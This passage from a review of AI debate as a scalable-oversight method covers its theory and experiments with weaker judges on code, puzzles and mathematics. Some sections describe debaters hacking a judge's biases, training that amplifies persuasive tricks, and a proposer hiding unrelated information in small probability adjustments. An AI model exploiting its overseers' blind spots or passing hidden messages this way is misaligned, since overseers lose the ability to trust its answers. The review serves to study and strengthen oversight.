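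Doubly-efficient debate should keep working as the gap widens, as long as the stronger system can write out its reasoning in steps that a person can judge. It doesn't help when a system's conclusion depends on more reasoning than the system can write down. An experiment would need to test whether models can produce such complete arguments for real tasks, and whether the conclusion stays the same when people's answers change slightly.

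### Prover-estimator debate and stable arguments

Prover-estimator debate keeps the efficiency of following a single branch but changes who has to find the flaw. The proposer (the "prover") breaks its claim into sub-claims. The critic (the "estimator") gives a probability that each sub-claim is true, rather than choosing one to attack. The proposer then picks a sub-claim and states whether the critic's probability is too high or too low. If the proposer names the right direction, its reward increases with the size of the critic's error. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and a person judges only the last round.

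If one of ten sub-claims is again false and neither side can tell which, the critic gives each a 10% chance of being false. The proposer has to pick one and most likely picks a true one, for which the critic's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the proposer obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one percentage point. The proposer therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw it can't locate either.

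An honest proposer also needs a way to win, since a stubborn critic could give low probabilities to true claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) prove that it has one if it knows the answers to all the sub-claims in its argument and the argument is stable. Stability means that if each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is the stability parameter.

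One example is a claim that most published studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all hold is much less stable, with ρ = 100. A 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false, because the error may fall on a different step each time.

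For a debate that splits the claim d times, the theorem compares the proposer's expected payoff V in two cases:

$$\text{honest: } \mathbb{E}[V] \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}} \qquad\qquad \text{any strategy: } \mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{\Pr[\text{correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

The first bound applies to nearly all questions if both conditions hold. The second limits the average over questions and requires neither condition. If a proposer is right 70% of the time, its average payoff is at most 70% of the honest amount plus η, a small error that the critic can reduce with more computation. Developers could therefore use the proposer's average payoff to check whether training had worked. If no stable argument exists, the proposer loses even when it is right, so the protocol fails by rejecting good answers rather than accepting bad ones.

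The bound on the critic's computation is less reassuring. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the critic's effort as comparable to the proposer's, but the bound grows with 1/η², and η is useful only if it is smaller than the honest payoff. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the guaranteed honest payoff is 1/4,096, so 1/η² is more than 16 million. The bound also contains 2³ᵠ for q sub-claims per round, which is about a billion when q is ten. A review of a hundred studies would therefore need several layers instead of a single list, with ρ multiplying at each layer. A trained critic might need far less computation than the proof allows, but the proof shows only that a good critic exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the true answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody could actually run it. Whether ordinary training would find such a critic is an open question.

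The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in its main theorem. The error came from defining stability in terms of conditional probabilities.

As AI systems get further ahead of their judges, prover-estimator debate should become less useful before it becomes less safe, because the systems' intricate but correct arguments will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical sub-claims as formal proofs and using debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The assumption that most needs an experimental test is that important arguments in research or engineering are stable. Experimenters could change a few sub-claims in real arguments and measure how often the conclusion changes.

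### How much human judgement a debate costs

Even a judge who is always right has limited time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) introduces debate query complexity, the smallest total number of bits a judge has to read from the question and the transcript to decide a debate correctly.

Suppose the answer comes from a circuit of a million logic gates. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names one that is wrong. The judge reads the gate's name, which takes about 20 bits, and three more bits for its output and two inputs. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. A billion gates require about 33 bits, only ten more than a million gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that debate can decide efficiently, where n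 is the length of the question. They also show that any debate needs at least log₂(n) bits if the answer depends on every part of the question.

This is the most optimistic prediction in the theory, since human effort would hardly grow as the gap widened. It holds for debaters with unlimited power and a judge who never misreads a bit. It also leaves out the length of the transcript, which is at least a million entries for the million-gate circuit. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, because checking one gate takes no thought, while deciding whether one step in a biological argument follows from the last may take a specialist a week. Testing the prediction would require measuring how much more time judges need to reach the same accuracy each time a task doubles in size.

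### Judges with predictable mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal work on debate usually avoids the problem of human error by defining the right answer as whatever people judge it to be. But training debaters against one judge gives them an incentive to look for that judge's mistakes.

A small experiment in Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper shows this happening. The judge was a neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters that saw the whole image took turns revealing them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Before each move, the debaters searched thousands of possible continuations with full access to the judge, so they played much closer to optimally than any language-model debater in the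 QuALITY studies.

With random pixels, the judge's mistakes were scattered across the digits, but in debate the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. The debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest one could not point to a dark spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. Strong play made the judge much more accurate overall, but her remaining errors were concentrated where the rules kept the honest debater from refuting a lie. This evidence is encouraging, though it comes from a task in which debaters cannot fake pixels and the judge lacks information rather than ability.

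Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata address this weakness in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues' summary, they argue that a judge's average accuracy matters less than her accuracy on the worst claims a debater can steer her towards. A judge who is right about 99% of possible final steps gives little protection if the proposer can reliably end the debate on one of the remaining 1%. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) looked for similar weaknesses in human judges. The researchers added rhetorical devices to one side of debates with known answers and kept only the debates in which the device had already swayed a model judge.

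A jury is the obvious remedy, and Voudouris and colleagues ask how to design one. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes will reach a correct majority about 90% of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for what happens when their mistakes are related. For K judges with error rate ε and correlation c between their errors, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

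$$\frac{1}{K}\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,[1+(K-1)c]$$

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges would only halve the variance. In tests with small language models as judges, the best three-member jury scored 89.61%, 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

Carro and colleagues found the same problem in debate. They gave model judges prior beliefs, many of them wrong, and enlarging the panels from three judges to seven did not reliably improve accuracy. Discussion among the judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, but it did not help panels of copies of one model. Carro and colleagues can't tell whether the models or the personas made the difference. Juries thus offer some protection against one judge's quirks but very little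 against a bias that people, or models trained on similar data, share. A more capable debater should be better at finding such a bias.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes a theorem that allows for human error, but it covers only one model and one user, with no critic. The user accepts a claim after enough checks have passed and rejects it at the first failure. More checks catch more false claims but also give a true claim more chances to fail. A user who carries out each check correctly 95% of the time would accept a true claim about 77% of the time with five checks and 36% with 20. In a debate, a good critic could point to the one check that matters, so the judge could skip the other 19. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how often a check passes a false claim, whatever the model does. Nobody has such a limit for human judges facing trained debaters, and measuring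 one means testing the judge on the claims those debaters choose.

### Winning honestly with another purpose

A debater can also influence the judge without causing any wrong verdicts. Many different arguments may win the same debate, and Holland and colleagues study how a system could use its choice among them. For example, a system that compares medicines could win every debate with true statements but always start with the ones that favour a particular manufacturer.

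In doubly-efficient debate, the judge penalizes the proposer only if its probability estimates are off by more than a set tolerance. Within that tolerance, the proposer can adjust each estimate slightly up or down to pass on information unrelated to the question. Each adjustment reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. These small adjustments don't change the proposer's chance of winning. Holland and colleagues propose checking for discrepancies that persist over many rounds. This reduces how much information the proposer can pass on but doesn't eliminate the problem, and it requires more work from the judge.

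As tasks get longer, this side channel should grow even if debate keeps producing correct answers. Experiments that score only the verdict will never detect it, so researchers would also have to ask judges what they came to believe about matters the debate was not supposed to settle.

### Whether the debaters can learn the right answers

The results so far apply to two debaters who play well and know how the judge decides. Real debaters don't know this at first and have to learn it from her verdicts. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work has mostly ignored this learning process.

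They also question whether computing power is the right way to describe the gap. No physical computer is likely to solve the hardest cases of the problems in PSPACE, so a superhuman system's advantage over people probably lies more in what it has learned about the world. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It seems to solve a problem that is intractable in general, probably because it has learned regularities in the proteins that actually occur. That would make the gap partly one of information, but debaters couldn't close it by quoting a text to the judge.

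In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters receive a stream of questions. The proposer suggests an answer to each one, the two sides argue, and they learn the judge's verdict but not the correct answer. When the proposer loses, it is hard to tell whether the answer was wrong or the proposer defended a right answer badly. The researchers construct cases in which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, whereas cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating debaters choose their arguments to find out how the judge decides, which debaters who only want to win have no reason to do.

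Wrong verdicts also do more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary learning. A learner that sees labels directly can keep its mistakes to about k plus a smaller term when k of the labels are false. For debate, Lechner and colleagues prove that for any constant d above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. With d = 20, ten wrong verdicts could lead to something like 200 wrong answers. These problems are worst cases constructed for the proof, and wrong verdicts may do much less damage on typical tasks.

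These results suggest that when the gap is wider, a question can be easy to judge in a finished debate even though debate cannot train a model to answer it. The more a system knows that its judge does not, the more its training depends on verdicts about things the judge can barely assess, and each wrong verdict may lead to several wrong answers. Inference-time experiments cannot test this. Researchers would have to train debaters on verdicts alone, corrupt a known share of those verdicts, and measure whether the models' error rate stays close to that share or rises to several times it. They could also compare opposing debaters with cooperating ones that receive the same number of verdicts.

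## Experiments with weaker judges on code, logic and mathematics

The theorems concern a judge who can read the whole question but could not work out the answer alone. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test of debate between language models that included this situation. They used nine sets of questions, and each question had two candidate answers. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, as in the QuALITY experiments. In the other six, the judge and debaters saw the same material.

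### Nothing hidden from the judge

Five of the six sets contain only text. MMLU consists of school and college exam questions, GPQA of very hard science questions, and TruthfulQA of questions that can lead language models to repeat common falsehoods. In PrOntoQA, the judge compares a correct logical derivation with a copy in which the researchers swapped "is" and "is not". In GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the judge compares two short programs, one of which computes the wrong number. The sixth set, MMMU, pairs college-level questions with images.

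The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Debate beat consultancy on the text questions, with consultants who again had to defend the wrong answer half the time. It did much less well against direct answering:

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, text questions |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
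| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Less accurate |

On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, the difference was not significant either.

Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the two judges in the middle of the table, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate had a small benefit or none. Carro and colleagues consider the same results consistent with debate working best at an intermediate gap in ability between judge and debaters, but this is weak evidence because only one of the four judges showed a significant gain.

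Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 from PrOntoQA, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. In six of the 12 from TruthfulQA, the question was ambiguous. Asking judges to reason step by step before answering either made no difference or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models have little practice at judging debates because developers train them mostly to answer questions, and they suggest fine-tuning judges for the task.

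When the strong model could choose its own side, it chose correctly on 84% of the text questions and 71% of the image questions. Judges again caught more of its wrong choices in open debate than in open consultancy, but were again somewhat less accurate when it chose correctly. The two effects roughly cancelled out for the strongest judge, while weaker judges were less accurate overall in open debate.

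### Stronger debaters without better verdicts

Kenton and colleagues also compared five debaters, ranging from Gemma 7B to a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that chose the best of four arguments. On the reading tasks, debaters with higher Elo ratings again led to more accurate verdicts. On the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, the ratings were closer together and accuracy barely changed. Every debater argued better for the right answer than for the wrong one, but this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's rating. Kenton and colleagues think the judge may have relied less on the debaters' arguments.

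Later in 2024, other researchers repeated the test on mathematics alone, again by prompting existing models. They generated 100 wrong answers to GSM8K problems, each with a supporting argument, and ran one-speech debates with seven debaters and four judges. Debate was slightly better than consultancy but did not consistently beat the judge's own answer. More persuasive debaters did not produce more accurate judges. The ratings also partly reflected how similar the debater was to the judge, since the GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, and the smaller Llama 2 judge with the larger Llama 2 debater.

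The upward trend from QuALITY did not appear in either result, but neither rules out that skill in debate can help when nothing is hidden from the judge. The debaters were 2024 models, and on grade-school problems they may find little that a decent judge would miss.

### Two confident debaters with wrong programs

In these tests, one of the two answers was always right, which helped the judge. Elasky and Nakasako, of Palaestra Research, removed that help by letting debaters write their own solutions and letting the judge accept both or neither. They paired GPT-5-mini as debater with GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B, on Python programming tasks and on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

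The results, published in February 2026, were mostly negative. Debate led to less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and more accurate ones in only one. Judges who saw the solutions with no speeches did as well or better in nearly every condition.

The worst case came when two GPT-5-mini proposers each wrote a program and argued about them. The judge accepted 30% of wrong programs when it saw no speeches, 39% after separate speeches from two consultants, and 90% after a debate. When both programs were wrong, its verdicts were 62% accurate in consultancy and 11% in debate. Elasky and Nakasako thought the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them had to be right.

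In a May 2026 paper with Naman Goyal, Elasky and colleagues offer a different explanation, attributing the rise in accepted errors to faults in the programming tasks. One task asks for a series covering a range of dates, both ends included. For 1 to 10 January that makes ten days, and both debaters wrote programs that returned ten. The judge accepted them, but the correct answer in the task's tests was nine, so the programs were marked wrong. A review of the original benchmark, BigCodeBench, flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. These faults make the 90% figure hard to interpret. The February post describes its tasks as already cleaned once, so the faults may explain only part of the figure, and a rerun on the repaired tasks would help show how much.

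One February result favoured debate. On ARC-AGI with a single GPT-5-mini proposer, choosing the best of four speeches raised accuracy in debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%.

### Five pairs on harder problems

For the May paper, Elasky and colleagues used stronger models and harder problems with more reliable answers. They took 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where every cell of the output grid has to match. They also used only one proposer, since two proposers have little reason to engage with each other when the judge scores each only on its own answer.

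In debate, the proposer gives a solution, the critic makes an opening statement for or against it, and each side then makes two more speeches. Consultancy uses the same solution without the critic. In two shorter versions, the judge sees either the solution alone or the solution and the critic's opening statement. Showing the judge the solution alone is the closest of these to how developers now use AI judges to supply rewards.

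Plain accuracy is a poor measure here. Suppose 74 of 100 programs are right. A judge that accepts all of them is 74% accurate and has caught no bugs. Another judge accepts 54 of the right programs and rejects 20 of the 26 wrong ones. It is also 74% accurate, and far more useful. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which begins with a separate score for each kind of program:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

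For correct programs, TP counts the correct programs the judge accepts, FP the wrong programs it accepts, and FN the correct programs it rejects. For wrong programs, TP counts the wrong programs it rejects, FP the correct programs it rejects, and FN the wrong programs it accepts. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The first judge scores 0.85 for correct programs and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43. The second judge's macro-F1 is 0.71.

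In a companion post, updated in June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, list the macro-F1 scores for all four versions:

| Debater and judge | Task | Bare solution | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
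| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points with the large Qwen models, the Gemini models and the Opus models. With a simpler judge prompt, the large Qwen pair gained only 7 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate. The gpt-oss and small Qwen pairs showed no measurable gain, though gains of up to about 3 and 5 points respectively could have gone undetected.

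A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favours a judge who accepts and rejects in more even proportions, even if the verdicts are random. Elasky and colleagues replied that for the large Qwen pair, random judges with the same acceptance rates would differ by about one point, whereas they measured a difference of 14. They also reported that ordinary accuracy rose, though by less than macro-F1, with gains of 7.6 points for the large Qwen pair and about 11 for the Gemini and Opus pairs.

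When Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant, who wrote and defended a separate solution, the judge's score did not change significantly with the large Qwen models and fell with the small ones. Double consultancy had closed most of the gap to debate in Arnesen and colleagues' QuALITY experiments, but the second consultant in those experiments had to defend the opposite answer, while Elasky and colleagues' second consultant could repeat the first one's mistake.

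### Fewer wrong answers accepted

Most of the improvement over consultancy came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. As a share of all verdicts, wrongful acceptances fell from 16.0% to 8.7% with the large Qwen models, from 18.3% to 8.3% with the Gemini models, and from 27.7% to 18.5% with the Opus models. Wrongful rejections changed by less than three percentage points. For a developer who uses verdicts as rewards, reducing wrongful acceptances is more valuable than reducing wrongful rejections.

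In the Opus pair, explanations and criticism had opposing effects. When Opus 4.5 saw only the bare solution, 21.0% of its verdicts were wrongful rejections and 16.0% were wrongful acceptances. Adding the proposer's explanation reduced wrongful rejections to 2.5% but raised wrongful acceptances to 27.7%, since it made both right and wrong solutions look more convincing. Adding the critic lowered wrongful acceptances to 18.5% while wrongful rejections stayed low. Compared with seeing the bare solution, debate helped this judge recognise more right answers but not catch more errors.

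One programming problem asks for a tree of n connected points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total s, where a point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, reached when every other point hangs directly from the root. The proposer's program refuses only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples in the problem statement, found no fault and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge rederived it and tried three points with a total of 3, a case that neither debater had run. The program builds a tree whose subtree sizes add up to 5, so the judge rejected the program.

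### When a critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues looked for what separated the three pairs that gained from the two that did not. The debater's lead over the judge in solving problems does not explain the difference. The large Qwen pair gained with a lead of 8.5 percentage points, while gpt-oss and the small Qwen pair did not gain with leads of 8.7 and 13.2. Whether the debater is better at checking solutions than writing them does not explain it either, because all the debaters were better at checking.

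Their proposed condition is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. They call the critic's advantage over the judge the critic–judge gap. It was slightly negative for gpt-oss and less than one point for the small Qwen pair, so these critics could give the judge almost no help.

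To measure checking, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the judges' reasoning and record whether each judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input. The table covers verdicts that turned out to be correct, with the range across the longer and shorter versions of each protocol:

| Debater and judge | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, critic present |
|---|---|---|
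| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

With the gpt-oss and small Qwen pairs, the critic's presence seems to have led the judge to stop checking. No person has verified Claude's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a drop from about 80% to about 20%.

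In one gpt-oss debate, the proposer's program was wrong for a single input, n = 0, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic identified that input but misstated the output as 0. The judge then drew up a table in which the program printed 1 because of a special case for n = 0, which the program does not contain. The judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

Critics made mistakes too, mostly by approving wrong solutions, which they did in 7% to 20% of all debates. They rarely objected to correct puzzle solutions (at most 1.7% of debates) but objected to correct programs in 3.0% to 10.7%. A false trace through a program can look convincing to a judge that isn't running the code, but the judge can check a false puzzle rule against several worked examples.

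### Better judges gain less

Elasky and colleagues then simplified the judge's prompt for the large Qwen debates and left the speeches unchanged. They removed the instructions that told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to trace an example itself.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.073 |
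| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 (not significant) |

The debate scores hardly move, while the consultancy scores rise with a stronger judge or a better prompt. About half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that handicapped the judge in consultancy. The sceptical instructions may have encouraged the smaller judge to invent bugs. In one debate it rejected a correct program that both debaters had endorsed, because of an error that the line above explicitly prevents. (The simpler prompt is not better for every model. It lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because more of its verdicts came out in an unreadable format.)

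This fits the first half of the proposed condition, since the gap between critic and judge is smaller when the judge is stronger. It also means that a reported gain from debate depends heavily on how well the experimenters set up the judge that works without debate.

### What rebuttals add

Speeches after the critic's opening made almost no difference. Full debates and debates that stopped there gave the same verdict on 99% of problems for the Gemini pair, 96% for the large Qwen pair and 94% for the Opus pair. With the small Qwen models, the rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but macro-F1 did not improve. Elasky and colleagues suggest a shorter protocol for labelling answers, in which one model answers, another criticises once and the judge decides. For the large Qwen pair, this used about half as many tokens as a full debate.

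Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found that three rounds were no better than one. Neither study tests the recursive debates described in the theory. A contest program is short enough for a critic to refute it immediately with one failing input. Rebuttals may also matter more during training, where Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that an extra turn helped a deliberately weakened judge but not their standard one.

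### The mathematics results

The May paper left mathematics out because a correct final number can come from a bad argument. In one trial debate, the critic approved a neat derivation that gave the wrong answer, 300, to a problem about sharing out sweets. In another, the answer was right but rested on an unproved claim that the critic had accepted. If experimenters grade only the final answer, a judge loses a point for objecting to the gap in the second argument.

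The June update of the post added mathematics anyway, with olympiad-style problems from three collections and corrected answer labels for one of them. It still grades final answers. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Debater and judge | Problems | Bare solution | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 738 | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
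| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 721 | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 745 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the large Qwen and gpt-oss pairs as successes because debate beat consultancy, bringing their total to five of eight pairs. For gpt-oss, however, the judge scored 0.750 when shown only the solution. Adding the proposer's explanations lowered the score to 0.682, and debate only restored it to its original level. Compared with showing the solution alone, debate clearly helped four of the eight pairs. The only one of these in mathematics was the large Qwen pair, which gained about 5 points.

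### Whether the judges checked or copied

Elasky and colleagues call their condition a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs. Both parts of the condition held for the three pairs that gained, and neither held for the two that did not, so the experiments cannot show whether the critic's lead or the judge's checking mattered more. General capability could also explain the results, since the Gemini and Opus models were among the strongest available at the time and debated only the puzzles, while the pairs that did not gain were smaller models working only on code. Separating these explanations would require testing a strong critic with a judge that doesn't check, and a careful judge with a critic no better than itself.

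A larger problem is that the judges may have checked less than the labels suggest. In the three pairs that gained, the judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's own, as it would if the judge had always copied the critic. The June post describes the judges' behaviour as "likely just rubber stamping", even though their prompts told them to verify. It also reports that judges recognised correct verdicts less often when the critic was wrong than when it was right. This recall fell from 0.875 to 0.466 for the large Qwen pair and from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss. Critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, which explains some of the drop.

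If the judge only copies the critic, the first half of the condition is nearly true by definition, because copying a better classifier always helps. The judge would also be unnecessary, since the developer could use the critic's opinion directly. A developer keeps a weaker judge because they trust it more than the critic, and that trust helps only when the judge overrules a critic that is wrong. The tree example shows that judges can check for themselves, but it's unclear from the scores how much of the gain depends on this.

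All the pairs also came from a single model family. Another commenter pointed out that this could bias the results in either direction. Related models may interpret each other's arguments more easily, which would make debate look better than it is. They may also share blind spots, which would hide errors that an unrelated critic would catch. Elasky and colleagues thought shared blind spots were more likely and planned to test critics and judges from different families.

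### A scaffolded grader

The critic in these experiments may agree with the proposer, and both can win if the solution is right. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments wrote that this setup "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge that is given another model's notes. The commenter argued that scalable oversight needs tests in which the debaters oppose each other, and that anything else only tests ways of arranging prompts.

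Elasky and colleagues acknowledged that their debates were not adversarial, because they had let the critic choose its side to keep the comparison with open consultancy fair. For training, they propose that the debaters compete for reward when they disagree, get nothing when they agree on a correct answer, and both lose reward when they agree on a wrong one. They plan to train models under both this scheme and a zero-sum one.

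The measured gains stand despite this objection, and a grader that accepts half as many wrong programs is useful to anyone training models today, whatever it is called. But the objection limits what the gains imply about systems far more capable than the judge. A critic trying to get a faulty program accepted could call it correct, and a judge that copies the critic would accept it. In Kenton and colleagues' open debate, the critic always has to oppose, so the judge at least sees a counterargument.

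Cooperation can nevertheless work better than assigned opposition when the models are honest. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two protocols for helping a weaker judge answer expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed. When each model had to keep defending its first answer, the judge was right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between a right and a wrong answer. When the models looked for the exact point of disagreement and could change their minds, the judge was right 62.1% of the time. Once the models agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, so much of the task of finding the right answer shifts to them. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models reason reliably and follow instructions, and they say that a dishonest model would threaten both protocols similarly.

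## Experiments that train models by debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but most experiments have only prompted existing models to debate. These experiments show how a judge handles the arguments a model already tends to make, but training changes which arguments the model makes.

Training can make a rare but persuasive trick common. Suppose a model has a trick that persuades the judge 90% of the time, while its ordinary answers do so 60% of the time. At first it uses the trick in only 1% of its answers, so the trick would barely affect the results of an inference-time experiment. If each round of training makes a type of answer more common in proportion to how often it wins, the ratio of tricks to ordinary answers grows by half every round. The model uses the trick in 57% of its answers after 12 rounds and 97% after 20. Real training algorithms are less regular,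 but they also favour answers that win more often. In a post about their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong optimisation will exploit the flaws of any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something else in the training prevents it.

Training also changes the measure of success. Kenton and colleagues mainly want the proposer to become more accurate, because they would deploy only its first answer and discard the critic. A poor judge can be enough to train a more accurate proposer. A judge who accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones makes many mistakes, but right answers still earn more reward than wrong ones. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on QuALITY but could not measure whether their answers became more accurate, because each debater had to defend an assigned answer. In the newer experiments, the proposer writes its own answer.

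### Selection as a stand-in for training

Reinforcement learning is expensive, so researchers at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies scalable oversight, imitated its effect in 2026 by generating many arguments and selecting the most successful ones. For each problem, they proceeded as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions and, for each solution, 50 critiques arguing that it is wrong. In the longest version it also writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
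2. A weaker judge reads each combination and gives a one-word verdict on whether the solution is right. The score is the probability the judge assigns to "yes".
3. The researchers calculate how each solution would score against a critic that draws m critiques at random and keeps the most damaging one.
4. They calculate which solution a proposer would submit if it drew n solutions and kept the one with the best score from step 3. They then check how often that solution is correct.

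Steps 3 and 4 need no further model calls. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom among N, the chance that it is the best of n random draws is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions and one draw, each solution has a 2% chance of being selected. With ten draws, the judge's top-ranked solution has an 18% chance and the one ranked 25th has a 0.03% chance. Accuracy therefore rises with n, the number of draws, if the judge tends to rank correct solutions higher, and falls if it tends to rank persuasive mistakes higher. Because n and m are separate, the researchers could also measure whether a stronger critic helps.

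Each question took about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost about $500, so the main experiments used only 28 questions. Without a critic, selection on programming questions led the judge to accept more solutions even though fewer were correct, so even this mild optimisation produced judge hacking. On ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic countered the hacking on the programming questions and on miniF2F-Lean, a set of theorems whose proofs a computer can check. Adding a rebuttal helped further on the programming questions and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the theorems.

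The critics' extra text does not fully explain these gains. A proposer given the same number of extra thinking tokens instead of critics did worse than with debate on programs and puzzles, but not on theorems.

Selecting better critiques and rebuttals did not significantly change accuracy overall, and an ordinary prompted critic was about as useful as the best of ten. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques had a large effect, whereas choosing the most damaging critique added little except on programs with rebuttals. This is a difficulty for debate, which is supposed to work because the critic is trying to win. The researchers suggest that their questions may have been too easy, or the proposer too weakly optimised, for a stronger critic to matter.

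On some programming questions a stronger critic did help, mostly by working out a counterexample. One problem asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network, and the proposer's program uses a wrong formula. A weak critic tried several small cases and found no mismatch, and the judge gave the program a score of 0.59. A stronger critic pointed to a network with two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and the score fell to zero. The critic claimed that the right value was 4, but it is 5, because reaching the first end takes one step and reaching the other takes four more on average. The program does fail on this input, but the judge was limited to one word and had no room to work out the value and catch the critic's error.

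Selection can only choose among arguments that already appear in the drafts, whereas training can gradually produce behaviour that the original model almost never shows. A model in training can also apply a trick learned on one question to all the others. The Arcadia researchers therefore regard success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for success in training.

### More accurate proposers and less accurate verdicts

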